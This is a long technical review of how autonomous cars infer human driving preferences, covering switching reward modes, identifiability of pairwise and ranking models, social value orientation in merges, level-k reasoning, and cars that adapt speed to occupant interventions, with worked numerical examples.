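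The 6% to 12% figure is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks. In the worked example, the average of overtaking and staying behind is (0.6, 0.6). The calm and hurried weights both give this average a reward of 2.4, a difference of 0%, although the two modes lead to opposite choices. The measure can also overstate a difference. Making every weight in one mode 10% larger would produce a difference of about 10% without changing which option the driver prefers. Basu and colleagues also report better evidence of similarity, which is that the learned weights pointed in much the same direction in both modes.

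They offer two explanations. One is that legal driving takes up only a small part of the space of possible reward functions. Finding that part used most of the queries, and separating two modes within it would take many more. The other is that the simulation may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry or frustrated.

Both explanations are plausible, and they call for different experiments. If the legal corner is the problem, more questions would help, and so would a task in which many driving styles are acceptable, as Basu and colleagues suggest. If nobody felt frustrated, more questions about the same clips would not help. These ten people's priorities may also not have changed much, especially since the evidence that delay makes real drivers less careful is thin. The shared starting point may have pulled everyone towards the same answer too. Finally, participants rated the car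 as passengers, and a passenger may want a gentle ride in the same conditions that would make them drive aggressively.

### Frustration that cannot build up

The equations allow a driver's mode to persist, but the version Basu and colleagues ran does not. They used two modes and set every entry of G to one half. The probability of being hurried then depends only on the last clip, not on the current mode. It is 80% after one crawl or ten in a row, and a single stretch of free flow lowers it to 20%, however long the queue before it was. This version therefore does not fit Ana, the invented driver who may still be in a hurry after making up her lost time.

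Suppose instead that G is "sticky", giving a driver a 90% prior chance of staying in the same mode. If the driver starts out calm and the mode-utility weights are the same as in the example, the probability of being hurried is 31% after one crawl, 51% after two and 65% after three, and it levels off at about 92%. This looks much more like someone losing patience. But to simplify the calculation, Basu and colleagues required all the switches that G permits out of a mode to have equal prior probability, which rules out a 90% to 10% split.

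The simplification also reduces what the robot can learn from the linked questions. With equal entries in G, the sum over hidden modes splits into two factors, one for each answer. The first choice affects the second only by determining which clip the person has just watched. If someone's first answer suggests that they were hurried, the robot learns nothing further from it about their mode in the second comparison, although a real bad mood would presumably last longer than one clip.

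The model could still represent growing frustration if φ included a feature that recorded it, such as Gong and colleagues' running total of lost speed. The mode-utility function could then make a hurried mode more likely with every second of delay, even with equal entries in G. But the designer would have to think of the feature first, and the context clip would have to be long enough for the total to be informative.

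*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* gives an example of this for motion sickness. Its controller predicts a passenger's sickness on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting), and the prediction accumulates over the trip. One simulated passenger, Zoey, enjoys speed until her sickness reaches 1, after which her emotion score drops sharply. Like the patience threshold, this is a fixed rule applied to a running total. The controller's smooth reward function had difficulty with such thresholds, although average emotion scores improved in seven of the nine scenarios across the three passengers. Researchers have measured how sickness accumulates in individual people, but a designer would mostly be guessing at how frustration accumulates in a driver.

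### Telling two reward functions apart

Learning from pairwise comparisons has a real limitation, but it is narrower than Basu and colleagues suggest. They cite Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2018) as showing that such comparisons can teach a robot only a single reward function, and they hoped to overcome this by modelling the switches in a driver's priorities.

It is easiest to see in a counterexample from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, put here in terms of driving. A driver can overtake, tailgate or hang back. Each option has a positive score, and the chance of choosing one option over another is its share of their combined score. (The score is the exponential of the reward, so this is the softmax rule again.) Consider two drivers who each spend half their time in each of two modes:

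| | Overtake | Tailgate | Hang back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driver, mode A | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| First driver, mode B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Second driver, mode A | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Second driver, mode B | 1/3 | 3 | 1 |

The first driver alternates between aggression and caution, and the second between wanting to overtake and wanting to tailgate. For any pair of options, each driver has exactly a 50% chance of choosing either one, so no number of pairwise answers could distinguish the two drivers from each other or from someone who chooses at random.

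Context clips can reveal the difference between the two drivers. Suppose a clip makes mode A 80% likely. The first driver still chooses overtaking over tailgating 50% of the time, but for the second driver this rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. So Basu and colleagues had a good reason to model the switches. However, using clips this way works only if they change people's modes, and the ratings in the study showed no significant evidence that they did. Basu and colleagues also leave theoretical guarantees for their model to future research.

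Exact ties of this kind are rare. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of models for pairwise choices, distinguishes strict identifiability, where every possible setting of the model can be recovered, from generic identifiability, which allows exceptions that a randomly chosen setting has zero probability of hitting. Zhang and colleagues proved that a mixture of two pairwise-choice models is generically identifiable when there are at least five options. So pairwise answers usually contain enough information to separate two modes.

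Their proof assumes that the robot knows the exact probability of every answer. With real data, a second mode can be very hard to detect. Suppose the driver with weights (1, 3) and (3, 1), who spends half the time in each mode, can also stop at the roadside, with speed 0 and clearance 0.9. The driver chooses overtaking over staying behind 50% of the time, and staying behind over stopping 64% of the time. A static reward function that matched both figures would predict that the driver chooses overtaking over stopping 64% of the time, but the true figure is 59%. Detecting a gap of that size with confidence would take several hundred answers, far more than most people would be willing to give.

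Richer answers, such as a full ranking, help because everything in one answer comes from the same mode. If the two drivers above ranked all three options, the first would put hanging back in the middle 26% of the time and the second 54%. These figures come from the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks a favourite by the usual choice rule, then picks again from the rest until all the options are ranked.

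Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, worked out how many options such rankings need. With three or fewer, a mixture of two models is not identifiable in the strict sense. With four or more it is. For larger numbers of modes, they proved generic identifiability when there are at least six options and the number of modes k satisfies

k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!

where m is the number of options, ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ! is the factorial. Ranking eight options would be enough for six modes by this formula.

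Ignoring these limits can lead researchers to describe with confidence groups that may not exist. Zhao and colleagues point to an earlier analysis of an Irish election, which found four voting blocs in rankings of five candidates. A model with that many blocs and so few candidates is not identifiable, so a quite different set of blocs might fit the same votes equally well. Similarly, a robot might identify "calm" and "hurried" modes in a driver when quite different modes could fit the same behavior equally well.

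People don't always have to rank every option. According to *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019), when there are four or more options, it is enough for people to name their top three in order, or to pick a favourite from sets of two, three and four. Bıyık's thesis extends hierarchical queries from pairs to choices among several options, which would let people pick favourites this way, but its experiments still use pairs.

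None of these theorems applies directly to driving, because they assume each option's score can vary independently, whereas a robot scores thousands of trajectories using a few shared weights. Having fewer numbers to learn should make the modes easier to separate, but legal trajectories that differ only slightly in their features provide little evidence about the weights.

### Several reward functions from one person

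Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) apply the ranking idea in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*. They note that a single person may need several reward functions, for example a usually timid driver who becomes aggressive when in a hurry. Their robot asks people to rank six trajectories at a time, the number the formula requires for two modes.

In one study, 24 people ranked trajectories for a simulated lunar lander. Before each ranking, the instructions told them either to land softly on the pad (60% probability) or to stay in the air as long as possible (40%). The learning algorithm was not given the goal. With queries chosen by information gain, it predicted people's later rankings as well after nine or ten queries as it did after 15 random ones.

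In simulations of the same task, volume removal did worse than random questions, and information gain needed about 60% less data than volume removal to reach the same final accuracy. This makes the human study by Basu and colleagues harder to interpret, because it chose questions by volume removal and may have wasted many of the participants' answers.

The lander study shows that a robot can learn two reward functions from one person's unlabelled answers. But the experimenters created the two modes by assigning very different goals. The model also has no rule for when the modes switch. It assumes that each ranking comes from a randomly drawn mode, so it can learn that a driver is hurried 40% of the time but not that slow traffic is the cause. Myers and colleagues deliberately left out the transitions to avoid making assumptions about them. The designer must also choose the number of modes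 in advance, although trying several numbers may reveal the right one.

Much of the work since then has returned to learning one reward function per person. *CRED* (2026) designs new environments for its questions, which makes the learned reward function work better in situations new to the robot, but it learns a single weight vector. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) also learns a single weight vector, and it treats a person's successive rankings as independent of one another once the weights are known. One method compared in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) infers a hidden summary of each user's preferences and stores it after training. This handles disagreement between people well enough, but a person who is calm in the morning and hurried in the evening still gets one summary.

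*From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) gives a theoretical treatment closer to the original problem. A learner repeatedly shows someone a pair of options, the pair can affect what situation comes next, and the person's preferences may vary over time in any way, even inconsistently. Hierarchical queries have a similar structure, but this theory has no model of the variation, so there are no modes or transition weights to learn. Other researchers infer switching rewards from recorded behaviour, without asking questions.

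Learning is easier when the robot can observe whatever changes the person's priorities. In the method from *Context Matters*, people compare two situations and say in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. In simulations, the method matched the accuracy of competing methods with a tenth as many preference questions. But the robot's inputs included the stove's heat. A car can similarly measure the speed of traffic, but it can't measure how that traffic has affected the driver's mood.

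Some systems let drivers state their priorities instead. In simulation, the system in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) takes preference weights from the user while driving and changes its style without retraining. *Drive My Way* (2026) combines a long-term profile of the driver with spoken-style instructions. It sets its reward weights according to the instruction and the traffic situation, after experts have reviewed the values. If a driver says they are late, the car doesn't have to infer a hidden mode. But neither system learns from a person's answers how traffic changes what they want, so if a driver gets impatient without noticing or mentioning it, the car will keep following the old priorities.

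## Judging how selfish another driver is while the encounter unfolds

A car can ask its own driver comparison questions, as in Basu and colleagues' work, but it cannot question the driver in the next lane. It has to predict whether that driver will make room after watching them for a few seconds. Whether they do depends partly on how much they care about other people's progress. If that concern can change during a merge, an estimate made two seconds ago may already be out of date.

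### Selfishness as an angle

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and someone else. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied the idea to driving. They write the orientation as an angle θ, which gives the driver this utility:

utility = cos θ × own reward + sin θ × the other driver's reward

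At 0° the driver is egoistic and ignores the other's reward. At 45° they are prosocial and weigh both rewards equally, and at 90° they are altruistic and consider only the other's. At −45° they are competitive and want to do better than the other. Laboratory studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite classify about 40% of people as egoistic and 50% as prosocial.

Suppose a driver on a motorway sees a merging car running out of slip road. If the driver keeps speed, the driver's reward is 1.0 and the merging car's is 0.2. If the driver drops back, the driver's reward is 0.6 and the merging car's is 0.9.

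At 0°: keep speed = 1.0 and drop back = 0.6

At 45°: keep speed = 0.707 × (1.0 + 0.2) = 0.85 and drop back = 0.707 × (0.6 + 0.9) = 1.06

The egoistic driver keeps their speed, while the prosocial driver drops back to make room. The preference switches at an angle of about 30°, so when a driver drops back, the robot can infer only that their angle is above that.

Even that assumes the observer has the rewards right. If traffic ahead has stopped, a driver loses nothing by dropping back, so an egoist may do it too. If a driver at 45° has lost patience in slow traffic and dropping back now gives them a reward of only 0.2, they will keep their speed. An observer who still uses the old rewards will conclude that this driver has become more selfish, when they have only come to value speed more.

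*SocialDriveGen* (2025) adds two objections. A single angle cannot distinguish a selfish driver, who cares a lot about their own safety, from a reckless one, who cares little about anyone's. The formula also uses the other driver's whole reward, including where they are trying to go, which people in other cars usually cannot see.

### Ninety-two merges

Schwarting and colleagues learned drivers' reward functions from recordings of traffic on US Highway 101. They then treated a merge as a game in which each driver's best plan depends on the other's. One driver picks the best response to the other's plan, the other adjusts, and so on until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing alone. This back-and-forth could take too long for a moving car, so they rewrote the problem as a single optimisation that a computer can solve directly.

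To estimate another driver's angle, the car predicts a trajectory for each of several candidate angles and compares each one with what the driver did. The closer the match, the more likely the car considers that angle. The car repeats this as it observes more of the driver's behavior, and uses the latest estimate for its next prediction.

Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 recorded merges:

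| Model | Squared position error, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline: drivers treat other cars as obstacles that stay in lane | 1.0 |
| Game in which everyone is egoistic | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Game with the angle re-estimated throughout | 0.753 |

The reported 25% cut in error compares the last row with the first. The more interesting figure here is the reduction of about 8% from letting the angle change during the merge, compared with the best fixed angle. The fixed angle could already differ from merge to merge, so differences between drivers don't explain this improvement. Something changed during the merges that a fixed angle could not capture, although an angle that the car keeps re-estimating can also compensate for mistakes elsewhere in the model.

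In the merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe in detail, both drivers looked egoistic after two seconds, and the one in the target lane left no gap. By five seconds this driver had dropped back, and their estimated angle had become more prosocial. Once the other car was in, they closed the gap and looked egoistic again. Schwarting and colleagues describe the driver as becoming more prosocial, but they do not argue that anyone's values changed in those few seconds. They conclude that estimating the angle improves prediction and that the angle differs between groups of drivers.

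In one of their simulations, the driver had a fixed angle of 80°. The car's estimate of it was poor before the two vehicles interacted, quickly reached the true value during the merge, and drifted away again afterwards. This happens because when nothing the driver does affects the other car, the other car's reward is the same for every option, so the formula predicts the same choice for every angle. The driver's apparent return to egoism after the real merge may therefore be weak evidence that the driver changed. The change at five seconds is better evidence because the cars were still interacting.

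Merging drivers also scored as more competitive than the others (p < 0.002). The angle probably reflects a driver's position as well as their character, since people who are running out of road have to push in. Once they have merged from a slip road, they are soon ordinary drivers in the lane, with the next car trying to merge in front of them, though their temperament has presumably not changed.

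### Switching policies at a roundabout

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, studied 219 encounters at three roundabouts, each between a car entering and a car already inside. They replaced the angle with weights on three rewards:

- Egoism is the driver's own efficiency, comfort and safety, averaged over the other driver's likely responses.
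- Courtesy is higher the less the driver's presence changes what the other would have done on an empty road.
- Confidence is higher when the other driver's response is easy to predict. Its measure is the gap in probability between their two likeliest actions.

A car that optimizes only for confidence in this sense can look overconfident. In simulations, it would chase or block the other car to limit that car's options. It kept an average distance of 5.7 metres, compared with 8.7 for an egoistic car and 10.3 for a courteous one. The courteous car also got through fastest.

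Wang and colleagues then estimated the weights of real drivers as each encounter went on. At the roundabout that supplied most of the data, drivers usually switched policy at most three times per encounter. In one example, both drivers started out egoistic, at moderate speeds. The entering driver then sped up and the other slowed down. The algorithm classified both as having switched to confidence.

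Some of these switches may not be real. The algorithm starts with a guess about the weights and multiplies in the evidence from each new stretch of driving, as if the weights were constant. If its first estimate wrongly rates a courteous driver as egoistic, the estimate will move from egoism to courtesy as evidence accumulates, even though the driver never changed. The count of "no more than three" switches also includes drivers who never switched.

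Traffic rules affect the estimates too, because a driver who stops when the law requires it will look courteous. Courtesy was the dominant policy of entering drivers 49% of the time at an American roundabout with a stop sign and 31% of the time at another with yield signs. At a German roundabout with yield signs, it was dominant only 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute this lower figure to culture, but they had just 25 encounters from the American roundabout with yield signs and 26 from the German one.

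They also used the estimated weights to reproduce the drivers' trajectories. Over a one-second horizon, this reduced the error by 19% for entering drivers and 3% for those inside, compared with assuming everyone is always egoistic. This suggests that drivers have motives other than egoism, but it doesn't show that they switch between motives, because a fixed mixture might have reduced the error as much. Wang and colleagues left what triggers a switch to future work, so their model has nothing like the transition weights in reward dynamics.

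### The same wishes, with different guesses about the other driver

A purely selfish driver may also make room, because they expect the other car to merge anyway. Suppose keeping speed on the motorway is worth 1 to this driver if the merging car waits, but −1 if it forces its way in and they have to brake hard. Dropping back is worth 0.6 either way. If the merging car forces its way in with probability p, keeping speed is worth 1 − 2p on average, so this driver will drop back once p exceeds 20%.

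When the merging car edges over the line, the egoist's estimate of p jumps and they drop back. An observer who ignores this risk will infer that the egoist's angle has risen from 0° to more than 30°, although the egoist cares no more about the other driver than before.

Level-k models describe where such expectations might come from. In the usual scheme, set out in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020), a level-1 driver assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best response. A level-2 driver assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. In some experiments, people have reasoned to level 3 at most.

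In a common version of the level-k model, level-0 drivers treat other cars as stationary objects. In the merge, a level-0 merging driver pulls across, and a level-0 driver in the target lane keeps their speed. A level-1 driver in the target lane expects the merging driver to pull across, so they drop back. A level-1 merging driver expects the driver in the target lane to keep their speed, so they wait. A level-2 driver in the target lane expects the merging driver to wait, so they keep their speed. All three drivers in the target lane can have the same reward function.

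Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, learned rewards and reasoning levels together from 30 recorded merges, assuming that each driver's level stays constant within a merge. On 15 other merges, their model reproduced drivers' decisions on whether to yield with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for a version in which everyone reasons one step ahead and 60% for one with leader and follower roles assigned in advance. The test set is small, so the difference between 93% and 73% is only about three merges.

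The assumptions about reasoning also changed the preferences the models learned. Under the full model, drivers in the target lane appeared to care mainly about progress and comfort. When the model instead assumed that everyone reasons one step ahead, they appeared, in the same recordings, to care mainly about safety and comfort. So a robot learning what another driver values also has to infer what that driver expects others to do.

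Tian and colleagues did not compare their model with one based on social value orientation, so their results don't show which explanation is better. They also suspect that reasoning levels change. They noticed that at the start of some recorded interactions, drivers seemed to compete briefly for a higher level to dominate.

Telling the explanations apart requires situations where they predict different behaviour, and a single decision is often not enough. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes a negotiation game in which level-0 and level-2 players make the same proposal. Likewise, the driver in the target lane keeps their speed at both level 0 and level 2. In any one round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players at every level from 1 upwards defect. For this reason, *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) measures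 reasoning from players' plans for the whole game. The equivalent for drivers would be the whole encounter, including when they start to brake and what they are reacting to.

An experiment could also change what drivers expect without changing what the other car would gain. If participants know that the merging car is automated and will never force its way in, p in the example is zero. An egoist then keeps their speed, however many steps ahead they reason, while a driver at 45° still drops back. In a simulator study of overtaking, Mohammad and colleagues varied whether participants believed the oncoming car was automated, but did not tell them how such a car would behave.

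### Newer measurements

Researchers still use the angle to predict what other drivers will do. In *SocialTraj*, Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025) feed it into a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a plausible trajectory step by step. The system observes three seconds of motion and predicts the next five. Its average position error on American highway recordings was 0.28 metres, compared with 0.35 for the best earlier model they tested.

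Zhou and colleagues assume that a driver's orientation stays constant during a short interaction, yet they keep updating their estimate of it. In their example merge, the estimated angle of the driver in the target lane rises from about 0° to about 135° and then falls towards 22° after the merge, all within seconds. During the rise, this driver kept moving at a low speed. Zhou and colleagues call 135° strongly altruistic, but the cosine of 135° is negative, so under their formula the driver would want to be worse off. The angle seems more likely to be compensating for errors elsewhere in the model.

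Fixing the angle at 45° raised the error to 0.31 metres. This doesn't show that individual drivers change, because every driver was given the same fixed angle. Schwarting and colleagues' older comparison is still the better test of that, because it used the best fixed angle for each merge.

*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) analysed 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo's automated cars. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort vehicles into two groups by how they moved, and labelled the groups cooperative and defective. When changing lanes, 69% of Waymo's cars were cooperative, compared with 58% of human drivers. When another vehicle moved in ahead of them, 33% of Waymo's cars and 26% of human drivers were cooperative.

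In their counts, human drivers also cooperated with 32% of the lane changes made by Waymo's cars, but only 25% of those made by other people. People may be kinder to automated cars, but the difference could also come from how cooperation was measured or from Waymo's cars choosing different moments to change lanes. The cooperative vehicles in this position slowed by 5 metres per second on average, while the others sped up, so a driver who had to brake because a car cut in would count as cooperative. Chung and colleagues warn that the data contain inaccuracies, and present the study as a demonstration of a method.

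They also estimated that people behave more predictably towards Waymo's cars. The "rationality" value for human drivers changing lanes was 1.54 when the car behind was a Waymo and 1.23 when it had a human driver. But the model fits separate utility weights for each type of encounter, and doubling the rationality value while halving those weights would predict the same choices. The difference may therefore be weak evidence about how people behave.

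In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate the angle from speeds and distances at every moment, without fitting a utility function. In their computer game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and both want to cross an intersection first. Players lose points for changing speed and earn 50 for crossing first, and both lose many points if they collide. Ninety-six people played 3,456 rounds against each other.

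In this calculation, a player's own reward depends on their average speed so far and their current speed, while the other player's reward depends only on that player's average speed. The angle is the arctangent of the ratio of the other player's reward to the player's own. A player's angle therefore rises when they slow down for any reason, and also when the other player has been going faster, even if their own driving hasn't changed. The two angles soon added up to about 90° in smooth encounters, where one player went ahead and the other gave way, but their sum stayed below 90° in collisions.

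This makes the angle useful for measuring whether two people's movements fit together, but a poor measure of what either person wants. The angle also cannot fall below 0°. Yang and colleagues justify this limit by saying that players had nothing to gain from lowering the other's score, but they paid participants according to their final ranking.

An AI player may not need to know why the angle moves. Yang and colleagues instructed a language model to aim for complementary angles, make the outcome predictable early, and consider which player had the advantage. The model was too slow for live play, so they trained a small network to imitate its decisions. In games with 24 new participants, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with a basic prompt, and 43% higher than when two people played each other. It was only 12% higher than with a prompt that put avoiding collisions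 first.

The game would also suit the experiment with an opponent who never forces their way through, because the observer knows how many points each outcome is worth. Players who knew that their opponent would always stop, but still gave way, would forgo 50 points even though there was no risk of a collision.

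## Cars that keep adjusting to the person they drive

A car can learn more easily from its own occupant than from the driver in the next lane, because the occupant can press a pedal when they dislike how it drives. Driver-assistance systems usually make no lasting use of these corrections. If someone speeds up through the same bend every morning, the system still takes it at the old speed the next day.

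In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) added learning from drivers' implicit feedback to a speed-control function already sold in production cars. The function uses map data to set a speed for every point on the route ahead, while the driver steers. It never exceeds the legal limit, and it speeds up only after the car passes the sign for a higher one. In earlier road tests, most driver interventions were voluntary speed changes unrelated to traffic. Drivers also intervened repeatedly at a few particular places but not at similar places elsewhere, so the new system adjusts the speed at each location rather than learning a general driving style.

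### What the system learns from an intervention

Three actions count as feedback: pressing the accelerator, pressing the brake, and changing the set speed with a lever. Where the driver does nothing, the speeds stay as they are.

The algorithm does not simply copy what drivers do with the pedals, because people react late and tend to overcorrect. It first stretches the intervention backwards along the road. If a driver accelerates between the 100-metre and 160-metre marks, each position d in that stretch becomes

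d′ = d − 0.5 × (160 − d)

The intervention now starts at 70 metres and still ends at 160. The algorithm never moves the start by more than three seconds of driving, and it moves it less near sharp bends. It then removes any jump in speed at the new starting point, averages the driver's speeds with the car's own, and smooths the result. Where the car planned 70 km/h and the driver chose 80, the car will drive at about 75 next time. If the driver raises the speed to 80 again, the car will drive at 77.5 the time after that.

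Changes to the set speed go into the new profile without averaging. If the driver changes the set speed shortly after a new speed limit begins, the change applies to the whole stretch under that limit. The learned speeds can exceed the legal limit, whereas the original function's speeds never did.

### Forty-three drivers

The 43 participants all used driver assistance regularly and came from various departments of one organisation. In a moving simulator, they drove a winding 4.5 km rural road three times with the original function, then three times with the learning version, which used their interventions from an earlier drive as its starting point. On the last drive with each version, they did not touch the controls, and afterwards they filled in questionnaires.

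| | Original | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speeds (out of 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of driving time with any intervention | 55% | 23% |
| Share with a pedal intervention | 22% | 12% |
| Share with a set-speed intervention | 40% | 12% |

All these differences were statistically significant. Forty people preferred the learning version's speeds, but only 34 gave it the higher overall rating. Several of the others preferred its speeds but marked it down because it gave no explanation for its behavior. For example, the display might show 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower.

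Schwager and colleagues measured the share of time drivers spent intervening, not the number of interventions. This measure explains part of the fall in set-speed interventions. With the original function, drivers had to set their preferred speed again on every drive, and all the time they spent at that speed counted, while with the learning version only new changes counted. Drivers benefit from not having to repeat a setting, but a car that just stored the last lever positions would provide most of that benefit, and the study did not test one. The fall in pedal interventions is better evidence that the algorithm helped, though everyone used the learning version second, when they knew the road better.

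The system refits its speeds to recent drives. It has no model of why a driver wants something different, and the one-hour experiment wasn't designed to change what anyone wanted. Suppose Ana, the invented driver with two modes, wants to take a bend at 70 km/h on calm days and 80 when she is in a hurry. If the two kinds of day alternate and she corrects the car with the pedals every time, it will eventually start at 76.7 on calm days and 73.3 on hurried ones. It will then be off by 6.7 km/h every day, while a car that always drove at 75 would be off by 5. If she uses the lever instead, the car repeats yesterday's speed and is off by 10. Refitting works when a driver's preferences last for many drives, but it can do worse than no learning when they change from one drive to the next.

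Participants also intervened by accident. The system learned from those interventions too, and participants found it irritating to undo what it had learned. Schwager and colleagues propose learning only from interventions that a driver makes consistently over several drives. That should filter out accidental interventions, but it could also filter out the ones Ana makes on days when she is in a hurry.

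### Like me, or more careful than me?

Most earlier systems learned a driver's style from manual driving, assuming that people want a car to drive as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues tested this assumption with 15 students in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018, first presented in 2017). The students drove in a simulator and later returned as passengers to experience four driving styles: their own, a defensive one, an aggressive one and another participant's. They did not know that their own style was included, and the researchers had smoothed out steering jitters that might have revealed it.

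On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. They also tended to prefer whichever style they believed was theirs (a correlation of 0.86), but their beliefs matched their actual driving much less well (0.40). A survey asking people whether a car should drive like them could therefore find strong support among people who would dislike a car that accurately imitated their driving. The preference for a more defensive style was clear in only two of the four driving tasks. In another task, several students chose the defensive car even though they had driven more cautiously than it did.

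*Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026) provides the newest evidence that people prefer automated cars to drive cautiously. Fourteen people drove on a simulated motorway and then adjusted an automated car's driving style on a screen. The automated car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, left larger gaps and stayed closer to the middle of the lane. Some of these differences may come from the software rather than people's choices, since the on-screen settings did not include lane position.

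*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study, found that only some people wanted the car to drive in their own style. Most preferred a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic.

In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics on Driving Style*, Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023) took 42 people along a real German motorway in an automated car that drove defensively. Defensive and moderate drivers found the ride more comfortable than more aggressive drivers did, although both groups felt equally safe. This suggests that passengers are more comfortable when the car drives as they do, but the study did not test an aggressive car, which the aggressive drivers might have liked even less. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, 24 people found two styles recorded from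 human drivers more comfortable and natural than a machine-learned one. This suggests that people prefer human-like driving, though not necessarily their own style.

Trust may explain some of the disagreement. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, gave 103 people written scenarios and asked how fast they would drive and how fast they would want an automated car to go. On average they wanted the car to go about 3 km/h slower. The difference depended on how much they trusted automated cars, on a scale from 1 to 5:

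car's speed − own speed = −9.83 + 2.01 × trust

Delmas and colleagues found that people with the lowest trust wanted the car to drive 7.8 km/h slower than they would themselves, while for people with the highest trust the difference was only 0.2 km/h. Vasile and colleagues found that trust rose after people had ridden in the automated car. Someone who wants a cautious car in the first week may therefore want it to drive at their own speed a few months later, partly because of how the car itself drove. This is only a guess, because Delmas and colleagues compared different people and did not follow anyone over time.

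The balance of evidence favours having the car drive somewhat more cautiously than the person does at first, then letting them correct it. But more caution is not always better. Schwager and colleagues give the example of a real drive in which the driver pressed the accelerator four times because the car was slowing down too early for two lower speed limits.

Imitation is still a common goal. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Like Yourself*, recorded 50 people repeatedly driving the same simulated routes and scored a car by how closely it matched a driver's style. A car could do badly on this measure even if its passenger preferred it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *STAGE*, also assume that people want something close to their own habits, but they provide a slider for aggressiveness, so someone who wants a gentler ride can choose one without the car having to learn why.

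### A stored profile plus today's instruction

*Drive My Way* keeps a person's usual style separate from what they want today. Thirty people completed questionnaires and drove twenty scenarios in a simulator. A neural network learned to turn each person's written profile into a list of numbers that matches a similar list summarizing how that person drives. The researchers froze this network after training, so the stored preference does not change as the person uses the car.

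Momentary instructions, such as "I'm late for work", work through the reward used to train the driving model:

R = w_s × safety + w_e × efficiency + w_c × comfort

The safety score is 1 if the time to a possible collision stays above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The efficiency score is highest at a preferred speed, and the comfort score is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within set limits. For each instruction and traffic scenario, a language model proposes the weights, the preferred speed and the thresholds, and experts review them. For aggressive instructions, efficiency gets more weight, the preferred speed is higher and the permitted time to collision is shorter. The driving model trains on these different rewards, so on the road it can respond to an instruction without calculating a new reward.

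In simulated tests, switching from conservative to aggressive instructions raised the average speed from 6.2 to 7.7 metres per second. In a version with fixed weights, where only the thresholds changed, the average rose from 7.75 to 7.86, so the changing weights seem to matter a great deal. The faster driving came with a lower success rate, 67% with aggressive instructions compared with 72% with conservative ones.

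The stored profile still affects how the car responds to an instruction. In emergency-braking scenarios, an aggressive instruction raised the speed from 8.1 to 9.6 metres per second with one fast driver's profile, but only from 4.6 to 5.0 with a cautious driver's. The overall driving score fell from 95 to 84 for the fast driver and from 99 to 97 for the cautious one. An instruction to hurry may therefore be riskiest for people whose profiles are already fast.

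To test the profiles, the researchers grouped drivers by style and checked whether the car's driving fell into the right group. It did on 11 of 12 routes for each of two drivers from the training data, and on 10 of 12 for each of two new drivers. A competing system that used a simple vector of speed and comfort preferences matched the right group on 3 to 7 routes. Ten evaluators gave the car average ratings of about 8 out of 10 for similarity to recordings of the drivers. These tests measure imitation, so they do not show that the drivers would enjoy being passengers.

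*Drive My Way* does not model how preferences change or refit a person's profile as they use the car. It also does not learn what "I'm late" means for a particular person, because each instruction has the same reward settings for everyone.

### Asking during the drive

The car can also ask a question when the answer would affect what it does next. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) first trained a driving model on many possible preferences about speed, lanes and following distance. During a drive, the car estimates how likely the person is to have each of these preferences. It asks them to choose between two actions only if the expected benefit of asking exceeds a threshold.

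One of their examples is a car stuck behind a slower one, with no room to move left. It can slow down or overtake on the right. Suppose overtaking is worth 10 to a hurried person and 2 to a calm one, while slowing down is worth 4 and 8. If the car thinks both types equally likely, either action is worth 6 on average. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, it can choose the better action for that person, which is worth 10 or 8, or 9 on average. The question is therefore worth 3. If both types preferred slowing down, it would be worth nothing. (The formula printed in the paper averages each type's best value before and after the answer, which would make every question worth zero. The calculation here follows the paper's description in words.)

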